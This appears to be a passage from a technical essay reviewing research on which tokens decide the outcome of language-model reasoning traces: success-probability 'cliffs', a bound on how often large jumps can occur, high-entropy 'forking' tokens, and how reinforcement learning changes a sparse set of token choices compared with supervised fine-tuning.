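Of the 358 traces with a cliff, 242 were wrong. Ko and colleagues don't say how many wrong traces had no cliff, but we can estimate the number from two sets of averages they report for the success rate before the cliff. One set covers all wrong traces and counts the rate as zero for those without a cliff. The other covers only wrong traces with a cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, these averages are 0.434 and 0.60, so about 72 percent of the wrong traces had a cliff. Since 21 wrong traces had one, there were about 29 wrong traces in total, and about 8 had none.

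The same calculation for all seven models gives about 520 wrong traces on GSM1K and MATH500. Roughly 290 of these, or 56 percent, had no cliff. On AIME 2025, only 11 wrong traces had a cliff.

Many of these failures never had a high probability of success. Llama-3.2-1B got all 30 AIME problems wrong, and its success probability stayed below 0.05 throughout. Across the three benchmarks, 52.5 percent of this model's wrong traces never reached the 0.18 needed for a cliff. By the estimate above, it produced about 176 wrong traces, so about 84 reached 0.18, and 53 of those had a cliff. The other 31 or so lost their chance of success in smaller steps, or in falls that couldn't be reliably distinguished from noise with 64 rollouts.

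For this model, a cliff was common but not universal in failures where it had a realistic chance of success. Failure in general can't be attributed to one bad token, because some failures were gradual and others came on problems the model could hardly ever solve.

### Why large jumps have to be rare

Researchers often report that critical tokens are a small minority. This would be true even if language models reasoned quite differently, because large changes in success probability have to be rare in a long text.

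Let $V_t$ be the success probability after token $t$, and let $p = V_0$ be the success probability at the start. If $w$ is a possible next token and $\pi(w)$ is its probability, then

$$V_{t-1} = \sum_w \pi(w)\, V_t(w)$$

This is the weighted average from the coat example. It means that the advantages $A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$ average to zero at every position. Squaring $V_t = V_{t-1} + A_t$ gives

$$V_t^2 = V_{t-1}^2 + 2V_{t-1}A_t + A_t^2$$

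The middle term disappears when we average over the next token, because $V_{t-1}$ is already fixed and $A_t$ averages to zero. The average of $A_t^2$ is therefore the average increase in $V^2$ at that token. If we add up these increases over the whole trace, everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t^2\right] = \mathbb{E}[V_T^2] - V_0^2$$

At the end of the trace, the answer is either right or wrong, so $V_T$ is 1 or 0 and equals its own square. Its average is $p$, which leaves

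$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t^2\right] = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

A model that starts with a success probability of 0.5 thus has an average total of 0.25, whether it writes 100 tokens or 100,000. Any token that changes the success probability by 0.2 or more contributes at least $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to that total. There can be at most $0.25/0.04 = 6.25$ such tokens per trace on average. In general, if $N_d$ is the number of tokens that change the success probability by at least $d$,

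$$\mathbb{E}[N_d] \le \frac{p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The bound can be reached. If the success probability starts at 0.6 and moves up or down by 0.2 with equal chances until it reaches 0 or 1, it takes six moves on average, which equals the bound of $0.24/0.04 = 6$.

In a trace of 10,000 tokens, 6.25 tokens make up about 0.06 percent. The bound also limits rules that select many tokens. If a rule marks 2,000 tokens in every trace, their root-mean-square effect is at most $\sqrt{0.25/2000}$, or about 0.011.

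These results apply to averages over traces sampled with the same settings as the rollouts. A single trace can have more than 6.25 large jumps, and the results don't cover greedy decoding, which doesn't sample traces at random. The limit is also higher for wrong traces alone. If half of all traces are wrong, they could contain every large jump and average as many as 12.5 each.

The formula also doesn't say how the total is divided. Starting from 0.5, all of these patterns add up to 0.25:

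| Size of each move | Average number of moves until success or failure is certain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 10,000 |

In the first row, one token decides whether the text succeeds or fails, while in the last row the text still succeeds or fails but no single token has much effect on the outcome. Only experiments can show which row is closer to how models behave.

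### A few jumps or many small moves?

Some single-token collapses are real. The 80 cliffs that remain at Ko and colleagues' strictest base threshold each lowered the estimated success probability by more than 0.50, and noise from 64 rollouts can't plausibly explain drops of that size. But at most one trace in twenty had such a cliff. The share would be higher among traces whose outcome was initially uncertain.

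Evidence on rises comes from Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. They estimated the success probability along traces from six models on the AIME 2024 competition problems, with 128 rollouts from each point they checked. They counted sharp rises ("insights"), sharp falls ("tangents") and late jumps from near zero in traces that ended correctly:

| Model | Insights | Steady rise | Tangents | Late jumps |
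|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 45% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 42% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 15% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 17% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 15% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. The table supports this only in part, since in four of the six models, fewer than half of the correct traces had an insight. Selecting correct traces also favours rises. If a model solves a problem on 5 percent of attempts, the success probability has to climb from 0.05 to 1 in every correct trace. A sharp rise can also extend over several tokens, so an insight isn't necessarily a critical token.

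Some of the rises were easy to explain. In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B's success probability dropped when the model tried an unhelpful inequality, then rose when it identified a symmetry in the problem and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. A final sharp rise came from simple arithmetic that the model often got wrong. Most late jumps came from guesses. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, wrote a long passage that made no progress, then gave the correct answer, 80, without deriving it.

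Bachmann and colleagues prove that the success probability, averaged over correct traces, never falls from one token to the next. Individual curves can still go up and down, so the erratic curves are consistent with this result, although the paper describes them as going against it. The theorem also follows from the calculation above. Helpful tokens are overrepresented in correct traces, and the average change at token $t$ among those traces is $\mathbb{E}[A_t^2]/p$, which can't be negative.

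Noise probably makes the curves look more erratic than they are. Ko and colleagues describe a steady rise as a curve that never drops by more than 0.1 between neighbouring points. With 128 rollouts at each point, noise alone would make a flat curve near 0.5 fail this test about two times in three over 20 comparisons. Longer traces allow more comparisons, which may be one reason fewer of them pass.

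Bigelow and colleagues found that, for most tasks, GPT-3.5's answers changed abruptly in a minority of responses. Their change-point model detected at least one abrupt change in 27 percent of responses to GSM8K problems, 30 percent for AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) and 43 percent for MMLU (questions from many academic subjects). The share was 63 percent when the model had to join the last letters of four names, but 7 percent for stories and zero for a simple coin-flip puzzle. When the method found no abrupt change, GPT-3.5 had usually been confident in one answer throughout. These shares are rough because each task had only about 30 questions.

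The survival analysis suggests that outcomes are more fragile. The average probability of completing a response without sampling an alternative that led to very different answers ranged from 0.13 to 0.33 across tasks. For the coin-flip puzzle it was 0.20, even though no response contained a detected break. A response can therefore look stable because the model happened not to sample any of these alternatives.

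These survival figures are uncertain, however. The paper's formula weights each sampled continuation by its own probability. Likely continuations already appear more often in a sample, so the formula counts their probability twice and can exaggerate the difference between two tokens.

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, measure directly whether change is concentrated or spread out. They estimate the distribution of answers at regular points and calculate $J_k$, the total variation distance between neighbouring distributions. For $K$ intervals, their measure is

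$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k J_k\right)^2}{K\sum_k J_k^2}$$

PR equals $1/K$ if all the change happens in one interval and 1 if every interval contributes equally. Across 16 models and four benchmarks, PR varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 even among traces from the same model on the same benchmark. Change was more concentrated than average where accuracy was highest, and more spread out where traces were shortest. A single description is therefore unlikely to fit all traces.

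The measurements are too coarse to identify individual tokens, since Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues checked only every 16 tokens, with 16 rollouts each time. The shortest traces averaged 56 tokens, or about four intervals, so their PR could hardly fall below 0.25. Noise also spreads the apparent change across the trace. If the true distribution stayed evenly split between two answers throughout a long trace, noise alone would produce a PR of about 0.64.

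The same problem affects any sum of squared changes computed from raw estimates. With 64 rollouts and a success probability near 0.5, noise adds about $2 \times 0.25/64 = 0.0078$ to the squared difference between two neighbouring estimates. Over 32 tokens, this comes to 0.25, as much as the true average total for the whole trace. With 16 rollouts, the noise reaches that level after only eight tokens.

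The 1,000-sample curves in *Forking Fast* largely avoid this problem. Their few sharp changes suggest that jumps matter, but the curves cover only two questions. Ko and colleagues have published the estimated success probabilities from their 1,610 traces, so other researchers could subtract the expected noise from each squared change and calculate how much of the total comes from large jumps.

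## Do high-entropy tokens decide the outcome?

Token entropy can replace rollouts only if it identifies the same tokens. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues argued that high-entropy tokens are the ones that steer a reasoning trace. They sampled a million tokens from Qwen3-8B at temperature 1 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. Of these tokens, 50.64 percent had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20 percent had an entropy above 0.672 nats. When entropy is below 0.01 nats, one token has a probability of more than 99.8 percent, so the next token was almost certain at about half of the positions.

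They then calculated the average entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times. The tokens with the highest averages include "wait", "however", "unless", "thus", "since" and "because", and words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". Those with the lowest averages are mostly word endings, fragments of source code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they often lead to different branches of the reasoning. Bigelow and colleagues had already used that name for tokens where resampling changes the outcome, including some punctuation marks.

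Other researchers have found the same uneven distribution. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy add almost nothing to the total entropy. The lists of typical words are less consistent. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) also finds "since", "therefore" and "thus" at the high end for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the top 1 percent of tokens by entropy are mostly terms like "sqrt" and "times" and formatting symbols such as line breaks, while "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" appear often among the tokens with the lowest probability. Some of the difference may come from whether a paper averages entropy over all of a word's occurrences or lists the individual positions with the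 highest entropy. A common symbol that is usually predictable has a low average but can still fill many of the top positions.

### Different temperatures for different tokens

To test whether high-entropy tokens act as forks, Wang and colleagues gave the two groups separate temperatures:

$$T'_t = \begin{cases} T_{\text{high}} & \text{if } H_t > 0.672 \\ T_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

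They varied one temperature while keeping the other at 1, and measured the average score on both years of AIME. Lowering $T_{\text{high}}$ hurt the scores much more than lowering $T_{\text{low}}$. Moderately raising $T_{\text{high}}$ improved the scores, while raising $T_{\text{low}}$ made them much worse and could make the model write nonsense.

Much of this asymmetry follows from the softmax. Suppose a position has two possible tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the unlikely token's probability rises to 0.09, so the model writes it nine times as often. If both tokens start at 0.5, their probabilities don't change. Raising $T_{\text{low}}$ therefore adds many more unlikely tokens, and it also affects four times as many positions. Lowering the temperature has more effect where the model is less certain. At 0.5, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.9999, which hardly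 alters the text, while 0.60 becomes 0.69.

The softmax doesn't explain why lowering $T_{\text{high}}$ made the scores worse instead of better. This suggests that the choices at high-entropy positions collectively affect the outcome. But the experiment changed a fifth of all positions at once, so the effect could have come from most of those positions or only a few.

### Uncertainty about words and uncertainty about the answer

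Most high-entropy tokens can't be critical, because large changes in the success probability have to be rare. On average, a trace can have at most 6.25 changes of 0.2 or more, which is 0.3 percent of the 2,000 high-entropy tokens in a 10,000-token trace.

To compare uncertainty about the next token with uncertainty about the outcome in the same unit, let $h(V)$ be the uncertainty, in nats, about whether the answer will be right:

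$$h(V) = -V\log V - (1-V)\log(1-V)$$

The information that the next token gives about success is the average reduction in this uncertainty:

$$I_t = h(V_{t-1}) - \sum_w \pi(w)\,h(V_t(w))$$

$I_t$ cannot exceed the token entropy $H_t$, but it can be far smaller. In the coat problem, the choice between "add" and "divide" has an entropy of 0.68 nats, and $I_t$, the information it gives about whether the answer will be right, is 0.27 nats. For the choice between "So" and "Thus", $I_t$ is zero if both words lead to a right answer equally often.

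Over a whole trace, the average values of $I_t$ add up to $h(V_0)$, the initial uncertainty about success, which is at most 0.693 nats. The 2,000 high-entropy tokens in the example have a combined entropy of at least $2{,}000 \times 0.672 = 1{,}344$ nats. So at most about 0.05 percent of the model's uncertainty about what to write concerns whether it will succeed. The rest concerns wording, the order of steps, the choice between equally good methods, and different ways of being wrong. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) makes a related distinction at each position by treating variation among scaffolding words as surface variation.

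Low entropy is more informative, because it limits how much the likely token can matter. If the model writes token $w$ with probability $\pi(w)$, and $V_{\text{other}}$ is the average success probability after all other tokens, the averaging identity gives

$$V_{t-1} - V_t(w) = \bigl(1-\pi(w)\bigr)\bigl(V_{\text{other}} - V_t(w)\bigr)$$

Sampling a token with a probability of 0.99 can't lower the probability of success by more than 0.01, but sampling an unlikely token can reduce it to almost zero. An error at a low-entropy position can therefore still ruin a trace, although if the correct token has a probability of 0.99, the model makes an error there at most 1% of the time.

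### Planning tokens and high-entropy tokens

If high-entropy tokens were mainly strategic decisions, they should overlap with the phrases a model uses to plan. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tested this without using entropy to define planning. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect all phrases of three to five words from a large set of correct solutions.
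2. Group phrases with similar meanings, such as different ways of proposing another approach.
3. Keep the 20 percent of groups that occur in the most solutions.
4. Count a token as a planning token if it belongs to one of the remaining phrases.

Most planning tokens were among the 30 percent of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of the tokens in that group were planning tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the others vary only in phrasing or calculation.

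The low overlap partly reflects the sizes of the two groups. The reported shares imply that planning tokens make up less than 6 percent of all tokens, so even if all of them had high entropy, they would make up at most a fifth of the high-entropy group. The list of phrases is also deliberately incomplete, which lowers the count further.

A planning token isn't necessarily critical either. The evidence linking planning to outcomes comes from experiments on whole sentences, not single tokens. *Thought Anchors* (2025) compared the final answers from 100 rollouts that kept a given sentence with those from 100 rollouts that replaced it. Sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty, for example by backtracking, affected the answers more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated.

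But a single calculation can also decide the outcome. In a trace from Ko and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had to factor 1,092 and wrote 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, with a 7 instead of a 3. The success probability collapsed at that digit, which the phrase method would count as execution.

### Replacing and removing tokens

In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,460 MATH problems that a model had solved and randomly replaced 5 percent of the tokens in each solution. Replacing the highest-entropy tokens reduced accuracy over 3.5 times as much as replacing the lowest-entropy ones. They hypothesize that high-entropy tokens mark strategic decisions, while the model can often repair a damaged low-entropy token from its context.

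This is evidence that high-entropy tokens matter more on average than the most predictable ones. But the most predictable tokens are a weak comparison, because many of them complete a word that remains readable when its ending is wrong. The random replacements also differ from choices the model might have made. Replacing "thus" with an unrelated word can break a sentence, but replacing it with "so" doesn't change the meaning. And because the experiment replaced many tokens at once, a few sensitive ones could account for the whole difference.

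The temperature experiment, in which disturbing low-entropy positions did more harm, does not necessarily contradict this result. Its low-entropy group was the 80 percent of positions with the lowest entropy, which can include digits and operators as well as word endings, and raising the temperature disturbed far more positions.

In a third kind of experiment, researchers delete part of a finished trace and ask the model to answer from what remains. Earlier results conflicted. Li and colleagues deleted up to 80 percent of the low-entropy steps without losing accuracy, while Huang and colleagues improved accuracy by deleting high-entropy tokens. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared such methods with random deletion on six models from three families.

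Selecting whole sentences by entropy offered no advantage over selecting them at random. The study reports the share of the original accuracy that remained after deletion, averaged over different amounts of deletion, on AIME 2025 and a set of logic puzzles. Keeping the highest-entropy or lowest-entropy sentences did worse than keeping random ones in 22 of the 24 comparisons. In the other two, it did better by 0.011 and 0.016, on a scale where 1 means no loss of accuracy.

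Keeping single low-entropy tokens helped in mathematics but not on other tasks, apparently because many low-entropy tokens in mathematics are numbers. To check this, the researchers copied the model's internal activations from the full trace into the tokens they kept. Keeping only numbers then almost restored the original performance on AIME 2025 with 10 to 20 percent of the tokens. Keeping high-entropy tokens brought no comparable improvement.

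However, deletion tests a different property from criticality. In a finished solution to the coat problem, the word "divide" is no longer needed if the number 80 is still there, even though writing "divide" made that number likely. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* also points out that several of these evaluations leave restated answers in the shortened trace, which inflates the scores. These experiments therefore can't show which choices decided the outcome.

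### How many cliffs are high-entropy tokens?

The cliff data allow a more direct comparison, because Ko and colleagues measured both the success probability and the entropy at every position. They divide cliffs into three types using an entropy threshold of 0.0561 nats, the lowest possible entropy when the most likely token has a probability of 0.99:

- A *deterministic* cliff is the model's most likely token at a position below the threshold.
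- An *uncertain* cliff is the most likely token at a position at or above the threshold.
- A *sampled-off* cliff is some other token at a position at or above the threshold.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of cliffs that belong to the type, the percentage of all tokens that do, and the ratio of the first to the second. A ratio above 1 means that cliffs are more common among tokens of that type than among tokens overall.

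| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 / 69.1 = 0.7 | 34.4 / 27.8 = 1.2 | 17.7 / 3.1 = 5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4 / 73.9 = 0.6 | 36.1 / 23.6 = 1.5 | 19.4 / 2.5 = 7.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8 / 64.3 = 0.5 | 41.9 / 32.2 = 1.3 | 28.2 / 3.5 = 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 / 66.8 = 0.3 | 25.2 / 28.3 = 0.9 | 52.8 / 4.8 = 11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8 / 73.5 = 0.2 | 25.3 / 22.4 = 1.1 | 54.7 / 4.0 = 13.7 |
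| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0 / 74.3 = 0.1 | 28.8 / 22.0 = 1.3 | 62.2 / 3.6 = 17.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2 / 77.6 = 0.6 | 29.8 / 19.7 = 1.5 | 21.4 / 2.7 = 7.9 |

Uncertainty alone raises the chance of a cliff only slightly. When the model wrote its most likely token at an uncertain position, cliffs were between 0.9 and 1.5 times as common as among all tokens. When it wrote a less likely token there, they were about 6 to 17 times as common.

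The test exaggerates this contrast because it counts only large falls in the probability of success. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens. It writes the first with probability 0.8 and then succeeds 90 percent of the time, and it writes the second with probability 0.2 and then succeeds 20 percent of the time. The success probability before the choice is 0.76. Writing the second token lowers it by 0.56, which is a cliff, while writing the first raises it by 0.14, which isn't. The position is equally important in both cases, but the test counts it as a cliff only when the model writes the less likely token.

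Ko and colleagues also repeated the classification with an entropy threshold of 0.325 nats, which selects roughly the usual top fifth of tokens. For Qwen3-8B, 21.6 percent of all tokens met this threshold, and they included 43.7 percent of the cliffs. For Llama-3.1-8B, 22.1 percent met it, and they included 72.4 percent of the cliffs. Selecting tokens this way would therefore find cliffs two to three times as often as random selection in these two models, but it would miss more than half of those reported for Qwen3-8B.

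Few of the selected tokens would be cliffs. The 1,610 traces contain 709 cliffs, fewer than one for every two traces. Even a 500-token trace has about 100 tokens in its top fifth.

### Cliffs where the model had no choice

The deterministic cliffs are hard to reconcile with the averaging identity. A token with a probability above 0.99 can lower the true success probability by at most 0.01, but the test for a cliff requires an estimated fall of at least about 0.18. Multiplying each model's share of deterministic cliffs by its number of cliffs gives 207 deterministic cliffs, or 29 percent of all cliffs. In the three models where Ko and colleagues checked, these tokens had an average probability of 99.9 percent.

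The sampling settings sharpen the conflict. Ko and colleagues used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen limit. The limit was 0.80 for the Qwen3 models, 0.90 for the Llama models and 0.95 for Gemma. At any of these limits, a token with a probability above 0.99 is the only one kept. Every rollout that starts just before that token must then begin with it, so the success probabilities before and after the token should be identical.

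Sampling noise can produce such cliffs. When the success probability is near 0.5, the test flags about 0.3 percent of tokens by chance. Noise alone would produce 207 deterministic cliffs if the average trace contained about 47 near-certain tokens written while the success probability was near 0.5, which is plausible because traces are often hundreds of tokens long.

The paper's appendices don't resolve the conflict. Ko and colleagues interpret deterministic cliffs as a bias shared within a model family, because Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B nearly always preferred the same token at these positions. The smaller model agreed with the larger at 44 of 46 positions, and the larger agreed with the smaller at all 37. But two related models would probably also agree on most harmless near-certain tokens, such as the second half of a word. A shared bias towards a wrong token could exist, but it wouldn't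 cause a cliff, because the success probability would already be low before the model wrote the token.

Six cliffs don't fit any of the three types because they are unlikely tokens at positions below the entropy threshold. Top-p sampling should have excluded these tokens, so the recorded probabilities may not always match the ones used for sampling. This is a reason not to treat every deterministic cliff as noise.

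If every deterministic cliff is a false alarm, and false alarms affect all types of token in proportion to their frequency, about 290 of the 709 cliffs are false alarms. This is a rough estimate from the published percentages, not a result from the paper. The same calculation gives about 67 false alarms out of 96 cliffs for Qwen3-8B, but only 42 out of 127 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The new rollouts from around the first cliff in each trace fit this pattern. The falls in wrong traces were much smaller for Qwen3-8B than for Llama-3.1-8B. In the 17 Qwen3-8B traces that had a cliff but ended correctly, the average fall in the new samples was only about 0.04. Ko and colleagues don't report these measurements separately for each type of cliff. New rollouts on both sides of the 207 deterministic cliffs would answer the question.

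Noise could also explain an apparent effect of model size. In both the Qwen3 and Llama families, a higher share of cliffs are deterministic in the larger models. Ko and colleagues infer that, as models grow, their errors come less from unlucky sampling and more from tokens they are certain to write. But if larger models have fewer real cliffs, false alarms will make up a larger share of the cliffs detected.

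Removing the estimated false alarms would strengthen the link between entropy and outcomes. Sampled-off tokens make up only 2.5 to 4.8 percent of all tokens, but they account for 38 percent of the reported cliffs across the seven models and would account for about 63 percent of the real ones. An unlikely draw at an uncertain position is therefore a better sign of a harmful token than high entropy alone, although most such draws are harmless too.

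### Better tokens that the model rarely tries

Low entropy rules out a fork only among the continuations the model samples. In the version of the coat problem where the model assigns 99 percent probability to "add" and 1 percent to "divide", writing "add" lowers the success probability by only 0.007, so neither entropy nor a search for sudden drops would flag the word. But replacing it with "divide" would raise the success probability from 0.20 to 0.90.

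Sampling more rollouts from the same model is an inefficient way to find such an alternative. With 64 samples from this position, there is a 53 percent chance that none begins with "divide". Top-p sampling at any of the limits used in the cliff study would never produce the word. Bigelow and colleagues' method would also miss it, because they tested only forced alternatives with a probability of at least 5 percent.

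Finding the better token requires forcing the model to try unlikely alternatives or using information from outside its usual continuations, such as a correct solution written by a person or a stronger model. Paraphrase probing can sometimes help too, if rewording the question makes "divide" the model's first choice.

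## Which tokens does reinforcement learning change?

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write words it rarely produces, such as "divide" in the last version of the coat problem, or it could mainly change the probabilities at positions where several tokens were already plausible. To find out which, researchers run the versions of a model from before and after ordinary RLVR over the same text and compare their next-token probabilities.

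### Uncertain positions stay uncertain

Wang and colleagues started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and trained it with ordinary DAPO. They had the trained model write 16 responses to every question in six benchmarks, then calculated the token entropy at each position in the responses using the base model, the trained model and several versions saved during training.

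After 1,360 training steps, 86.67 percent of the positions in the base model's top 20 percent by entropy were still in the top 20 percent. Two unrelated selections of this size would share only 20 percent of their positions. About 2.7 percent of all positions left the high-entropy group, and as many entered it. Some of these were probably so close to the cutoff that a slight change in entropy moved them across it. Most of the decline in overlap happened between steps 112 and 160, when it fell from 98.7 to 93.0 percent, and between steps 800 and 864, when it fell from 93.0 to 87.5 percent.

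Reinforcement learning also changed entropy most where it was already high. Wang and colleagues grouped positions by their entropy in the base model and found that entropy rose more, on average, in the higher-entropy groups, while low entropies barely changed.

Entropy can stay the same even when training changes which token is most likely. Suppose the base model gives "add" a probability of 0.8 and "divide" 0.2, and the trained model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The entropy is 0.50 nats in both cases, but the trained model usually produces "divide", the correct method.

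### Measuring a change of preference

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the probabilities themselves. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages two distributions and measures how far each lies from that average. If the base model gives token $j$ a probability of $p_j$ and the trained model gives it $q_j$, then

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{m_j}, \qquad m_j = \frac{p_j+q_j}{2}$$

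Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. JS divergence is 0 when the two models give every token the same probability, and has a maximum of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ when no token has a nonzero probability under both. For the reversal from "add" to "divide", it is 0.193.

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-32B and two models trained from it, one with DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, with GRPO. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in AIME 2024 and 2025, and the researchers calculated the divergence from the base model at every position. On AIME 2024, the divergence was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL.

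These percentages depend partly on how the researchers calculated the divergence. They first applied top-p sampling with a limit of 0.7, so any token with a probability of at least 0.7 became the only option. If training raises a token's probability from 0.72 to 0.99, the measured divergence is zero. A tiny change can also produce a large divergence. If there are two possible tokens and the likelier one falls from 0.71 to 0.69, the second becomes available and the divergence is 0.12. Meng and colleagues repeated the calculation with estimates of the full distributions and still found that changes were sparse, so top-p truncation doesn't explain the main result.

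SimpleRL changed fewer positions than DAPO, but it also improved accuracy less. On AIME 2024, 25.5 percent of the SimpleRL model's attempts were correct, compared with 44.8 percent for the DAPO model and 8.2 percent for the base model. The two training runs differed in several ways, so Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO twice, changing only the upper clipping limit. Training with the stricter limit of 0.20 changed fewer positions than training with the usual 0.28, but its largest changes were bigger. It also left the model with lower entropy at the positions that changed.

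### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given solutions token by token. When Meng and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-32B, it changed many more positions than DAPO did, and the changes were larger. Divergence was highest near the start of a response for both methods, but after supervised fine-tuning it stayed elevated throughout.

Reinforcement learning also changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, less than supervised fine-tuning did. Meng and colleagues divided the sum of the absolute changes by the combined size of the weights before and after training. With the same amount of data and number of steps, the ratio in the 32B model was 0.00143 for reinforcement learning and 0.00347 for supervised fine-tuning. In the 7B model, the ratios were 0.00136 and 0.00944.

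One likely reason is the source of the training text. In RLVR, a model learns from its own responses, so it samples a token with a probability of 1 percent only about once in every hundred times it reaches the same prefix. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever token the given solution contains, however unlikely it was. The 42,000 examples used for the 32B model came from a dataset distilled from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and reproducing that model's style would itself require many changes. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the text's source.

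Wang and colleagues suggest that entropy may help explain why reinforcement learning often generalizes to unfamiliar tasks better than supervised fine-tuning. They propose that supervised fine-tuning removes uncertainty at high-entropy positions and leaves the model with fewer ways to reason. Meng and colleagues found much lower entropy after supervised fine-tuning at the positions that changed most, but they didn't test whether the lower entropy made the model generalize less well.

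### Confident choices can change too

Positions that hardly changed under RLVR mostly had low entropy in the base model, but positions that changed more did not always have high entropy. Under SimpleRL, positions with a divergence above 0.1 were concentrated where the base model's entropy was high. Under DAPO, they covered a wide range of entropies, including low ones. In the 7B experiment, the looser clipping limit also led to a larger share of changes at low-entropy positions.

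This is consistent with the stable entropies that Wang and colleagues found, because their result is an average over many positions and a few large changes have little effect on it. Reversing a preference, as with "add" and "divide", can also leave the entropy unchanged.

Other work supports a strong link between a position's base-model entropy and how much training changes it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared the 10 percent of positions with the largest KL divergence to the rest. A random position from the top 10 percent had higher base-model entropy than a random position from the rest about 95 percent of the time. But entropy was poor at identifying the 10 percent of tokens whose probability fell most in training, relative to their original probability. The best single measure from the base model scored only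 0.63 on this task, where 0.5 is chance.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaced the base model's token with the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, which affected 1.2 to 8.3 percent of tokens. This matched the trained model's performance for one 7B pair of base and trained models, came close for another, and substantially improved on the base model in the other pairs. The base model's entropy can therefore be used to find many of the places where a better token would help, although the replacement tokens still came from the trained model.

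The trained model's top-ranked token was usually one that the base model already ranked highly. Meng and colleagues compared the two models' rankings at positions with a divergence above 0.1. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time under DAPO and more than 90 percent under SimpleRL. About 30 percent of the time it was already first, so training had changed its probability but not its rank.

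Training rarely made a very unlikely token the first choice. Under DAPO, about 5 percent of the first choices at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and under SimpleRL almost none did. A change from "add" to "divide" in the 99-to-1 version of the coat problem would therefore be unusual but possible. Meng and colleagues suggest that such changes may have a disproportionate effect, but they didn't measure it separately.

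### Swapping tokens between the two models

Some of these changes may affect only the wording. To test whether the changed positions account for the gain, Meng and colleagues combined the two models in a procedure called cross-sampling:

1. Choose a primary model to write most of the response, and a second model to supply the substitutes.
2. At each position, give both models the same prefix and calculate the JS divergence between their predictions.
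3. If the divergence is above a threshold, sample the next token from the second model. Otherwise, sample it from the primary model.
4. Add the token to the shared prefix and continue.
5. To measure the effect of the first $k$ swaps, let the primary model finish the response alone after swap $k$ and check the answer.

In forward cross-sampling, the base model is the primary model and the trained model supplies substitutes. Reverse cross-sampling exchanges their roles. The thresholds for the 32B models ranged from 0.03 to 0.10. Sometimes both models draw the same token at a swap position, so the table counts only swaps where the drawn tokens differed:

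| Test | Model | Direction | Substituted tokens | Share of response | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% → above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% → below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% → above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% → below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% → above 14% |
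| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.73% | 12.7% → below 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 230 | 6.47% | 5% → above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 181 | 9.89% | 32% → below 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, replacing an average of 38 tokens per response with SimpleRL's tokens raised the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy. In the reverse test, putting 29 of the base model's tokens into SimpleRL's responses removed the gain. Most of those base-model tokens looked reasonable, and many seemed interchangeable with the ones they replaced.

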